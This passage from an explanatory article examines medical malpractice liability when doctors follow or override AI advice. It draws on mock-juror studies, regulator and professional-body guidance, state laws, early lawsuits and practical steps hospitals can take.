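They expected the law to change as AI improved. HealthExec quotes their prediction that doctors would be able to defend departing from standard care by citing an AI's advice "well before" courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice. The experiments suggest that jurors may already be inclined to accept that defence and to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice.

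### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy case

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave this case to US adults in March 2020. In each version, the AI recommended either the standard or the unusual dose, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

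Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, and German laypeople for comparison. The table shows the average ratings.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
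|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper gives the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

In 2020, mock jurors scored a doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against it. If they had cared only about standard care, as in Price and colleagues' analysis, the first two rows of the table would be equal. A doctor who gave the unusual dose also scored 1.22 points lower without the AI's support. Giving the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68 points, so the AI's agreement mattered almost twice as much. Tobia and colleagues concluded that negligence law might even encourage doctors to follow AI.

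The 2023 US results show the same pattern, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but with much smaller differences. The AI's agreement raised ratings by 0.42 points and the standard dose by 0.29. Even the doctor in the worst position, who had rejected standard advice to give an unusual dose, averaged 4.74, above the midpoint of the scale. The German physicians were the most lenient, and rated following the AI about equally highly whether or not its advice was standard.

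These participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and they did so without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Both groups of researchers also excluded many people who failed comprehension or attention checks, including about a third of those who finished the 2020 survey. Tobia and colleagues got similar results with everyone included, which is reassuring because a real jury may include people who would fail such checks.

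A more important limitation for tools like OpenEvidence is that the hospital in these experiments had adopted the AI and used it routinely. Jurors might be less forgiving of a doctor who followed an app on her own phone. The experiments also had no version without AI, so the results can't show whether consulting a tool makes a doctor more or less likely to lose a case.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI flagged

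Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a different situation in *NEJM AI* in 2025, in which a radiologist misses an abnormality on a scan. In the study, 1,334 US adults read about either a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. The table shows how many held the radiologist liable. The figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology and so has an interest in the subject.

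| Missed abnormality | AI missed it too | AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Judging such a radiologist more harshly is partly reasonable. If the AI found the bleed, it was visible on the scan, and the radiologist had a second chance to see it. But jurors know that the AI was right, which the radiologist did not know when deciding. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, and the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. An AI's error rate could therefore be important evidence for the defence.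 A doctor who overrides a literature tool would struggle to produce an equivalent figure, because nobody knows how often the tool is wrong on questions like hers.

Bernstein and colleagues published a further study in *Nature Health* in March 2026, with nearly 300 mock jurors. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes the mock case, in which a radiologist again missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Almost 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice and made the same error.

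The study doesn't show why, but jurors may have taken the second look as a sign of care. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second look would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. For a doctor who uses an LLM, the closest equivalent is probably writing down her own plan before reading the AI's, though a jury would learn of this only if she kept the note.

### Blame for following and for overriding

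A doctor can face blame whether she follows an AI or overrides it. The patient's lawyer will ask why she didn't check advice that was wrong, or why she ignored an on-screen warning that was right. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this a "no-win" position, in which doctors have to rely on opaque tools but are fully accountable for the results. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported that researchers had found that doctors who disagree with AI are at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

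The two risks are not equal, though, and they also depend on how likely the patient is to come to harm, as Tobia and colleagues point out:

legal risk = probability of harm × probability of liability if there is harm

Suppose juries find a doctor liable 30% of the time when she follows advice that turns out to be wrong, and 60% of the time when she rejects advice that turns out to be right. These percentages are invented, but they reflect the direction of the mock jury results. Suppose also that either mistake always harms the patient, who always sues.

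| How likely the doctor thinks it is that the AI is wrong | Legal risk if she follows it | Legal risk if she rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 18% | 24% |
| 67% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 27% | 6% |

A doctor who is nearly certain that the advice is wrong is still legally safer rejecting it. But if following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, the patient is better off when the doctor rejects any advice that is more likely wrong than right. When the doctor thinks the chance that the advice is wrong is between 50% and 67%, she protects herself from liability by following it, even though she believes it is probably wrong.

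Such an incentive would help somewhat where clinicians reject too much sound advice, as they did in Kenya. But it would make overreliance worse, and doctors in the Lahore and CORA studies already followed wrong advice without any threat of a lawsuit. Tacconelli and colleagues expect any influence of legal risk on doctors' treatment choices to be indirect, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

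### What regulators and professional bodies require

Professional rules mostly leave the responsibility with the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, said in 2024 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decision and should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting its advice. In its view, following the advice without such a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The World Medical Association's 2025 statement on AI also calls for a physician to stay involved.

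Britain's regulator of doctors, the General Medical Council (GMC), has similar guidance. The GMC says doctors "are responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI", according to the British health service magazine HSJ (2026). It also wants doctors to talk to patients about the use of innovative technologies, the alternatives and any uncertainties.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants responsibility divided more broadly. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports on an AMA issue brief that sets out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA represents doctors, and courts don't have to follow its brief.

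Since September 2025, Texas law has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use AI. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label messages about a patient's care that generative AI wrote, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Delaware has barred AI from holding medical licences or using titles such as "physician", according to Rock Health's *Doctor Who?*. The Texas and California laws rely on a clinician's review, which may miss what the AI left out.

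### Complaints and lawsuits so far

No court appears to have decided a malpractice claim against a doctor over an LLM's advice, but the first cases may be coming in England. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. These claims may involve other kinds of AI, such as image analysis.

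Complaints to regulators are also rare. HSJ reports that the GMC received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Two of the 2025 complaints led to investigations, one of which was still open in July. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. These numbers are very small given how many clinicians use AI, but patients often don't know that a clinician consulted it.

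The best-known lawsuits over medical advice from LLMs involve patients who asked a chatbot themselves. In July 2026, Florida pastor Scott Winters sued OpenAI, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay at home and move less, and that he nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* says the case may be the first to test whether product liability can cover the design of such a chatbot.

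If Winters wins, patients harmed by a doctor's use of an LLM may find it easier to sue its developer too. But no doctor had passed on ChatGPT's advice to Winters. When a doctor does pass on an LLM's advice, the developer could argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

Lawsuits over a surgical device show how a patient might obtain evidence against a developer. Two American patients had strokes after sinus surgery with TruDi, a navigation system with AI features, and blame the system. Its maker, Acclarent, denies the claims. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports that in September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition about the disclosure of redacted parts of documents. The ruling did not decide whether the system caused the injuries, but such documents could show what a developer knew about its product's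 errors, which a doctor cannot find out.

### Whether the doctor should carry the liability

The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that she knows the patient and can stop an error before it does harm. A developer can't know that a patient is pregnant if nobody entered it. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts consider the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, cites Abràmoff and colleagues, who would hold makers liable for autonomous AI and clinicians liable when they can evaluate the output independently.

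The opponents dispute that last condition. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs damage to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the damage and protects the technology's reputation. A surgeon with five minutes, 33 references and no training in neurology has only limited control over an answer about Parkinson's disease.

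*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* goes further and calls it a "legal fiction" that AI systems are only ever advisory. It argues that clinicians are very unlikely to catch most of an AI's errors, especially if their employer has told them that the AI performs better than they do. If no reasonable doctor would have noticed the error, the doctor wasn't negligent, and if the learned intermediary doctrine also protects the developer, the patient may get no compensation.

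Defenders of the current position can reply that the standard of care already allows doctors to rely on things they can't check, such as laboratory results, as they always have. A court doesn't expect a doctor to repeat a blood test. But a laboratory is responsible for its own mistakes, so the comparison supports holding developers responsible for theirs.

Another objection is that doctors will check less if someone else pays for the errors. That would be a serious problem if developers took on all the liability, but few people propose this. *Beyond Automation* argues that responsibility "can be distributed without becoming dissolved", and that product defects, organisational failures and professional fault need to be assessed separately.

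For the apixaban patient, such an assessment could work as follows. If the tool misquoted the label, the developer caused the error, but the doctor could have found it in under a minute by opening the link. If the doctor left out the patient's weight and the tool didn't prompt for it, both contributed. If the hospital bought a tool that used only European labels for its American patients, it would be mainly at fault, since it chose the tool and its doctors may not have known this.

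This seems fairer than blaming whoever signed the prescription, and it gives each party a reason to fix what it controls. It would also make lawsuits slower and more expensive, because the patient might have to sue three defendants who blame each other.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in negligence cases, wants a change in UK law. The society argues that doctors should not automatically bear the liability when a tool that someone else developed, supplied or implemented contributes to harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. It has a financial interest in this, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. It wants AI to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, BreezyScroll reports. Patients can claim under that Act for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless.

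They would still have to prove that the LLM was defective, which is difficult. A pacemaker that fails is clearly defective, but a tool that answers 49 of 50 questions correctly may not be, particularly if doctors without it would have got five wrong. NHS Resolution also warns that current product liability law may not cover harm that appears only years later.

No-fault compensation, which New Zealand already has for treatment injuries, would avoid these arguments. A public fund pays injured patients without requiring them to show whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was to blame. But if developers pay the same into the fund whether or not their tools are safe, they have less reason to improve them. Fees that rise with a tool's measured error rate could restore some of that incentive.

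In November 2026, Bettelheim reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that some doctors were seeking protection from liability for errors made by AI. Unless developers or a fund took over the cost, such a shield would only move the loss from doctors to patients.

### What hospitals can do

Hospitals can reduce the risk before these legal questions are settled. NHS Resolution advises them to log permitted uses and the version of each tool in use at a given time, including the specific literature the tool points to. For a tool like OpenEvidence, which has no version numbers, the hospital would need to save the answer itself so that a doctor sued three years later could show what she had read.

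Hospitals should also approve tools before their staff use them and make sure the contract requires the manufacturer to have adequate indemnity cover. Without this term, the hospital may have to pay for the manufacturer's errors. Banning unapproved AI tools won't remove the hospital's liability. NHS Resolution's scheme still covers negligence claims when staff use them to treat NHS patients in the course of their work.

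Doctors should record why they followed or overrode a recommendation. Sokol adds that the reason cannot just be that the system recommended it. A note saying "OpenEvidence recommended 5 mg" would not be enough, but "5 mg, because she meets only one of the three conditions on the label" would be. Writing the second note takes a few seconds and makes the doctor look at the label.

Logs can also help the patient's case. A record that a doctor dismissed a correct warning without comment would be strong evidence against her, and some hospitals may be tempted to keep no log for that reason. That would be short-sighted, because they would also lose the evidence for every sound decision and be less able to find out how often the tool is wrong.

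To learn that, a hospital has to review decisions where nothing seemed to go wrong as well as complaints. Every three months, a specialist could judge the tool's advice and the doctor's decision for 200 logged questions, half where the doctor followed the advice and half where she didn't. The specialist should also look for treatments that neither the tool nor the doctor mentioned. NHS Resolution recommends monitoring tools for "drift", a gradual change in performance, with set thresholds and a way for staff to report problems.

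None of this helps much if doctors have no time to check. NHS Resolution says clinicians should "always check" an AI's result before using it in a clinical decision. A hospital that tells its doctors to check everything without giving them time to do so mainly creates evidence that could be used against them. It could instead require checks only when an error would be dangerous or the doctor is working outside her field, and set aside time for those checks.
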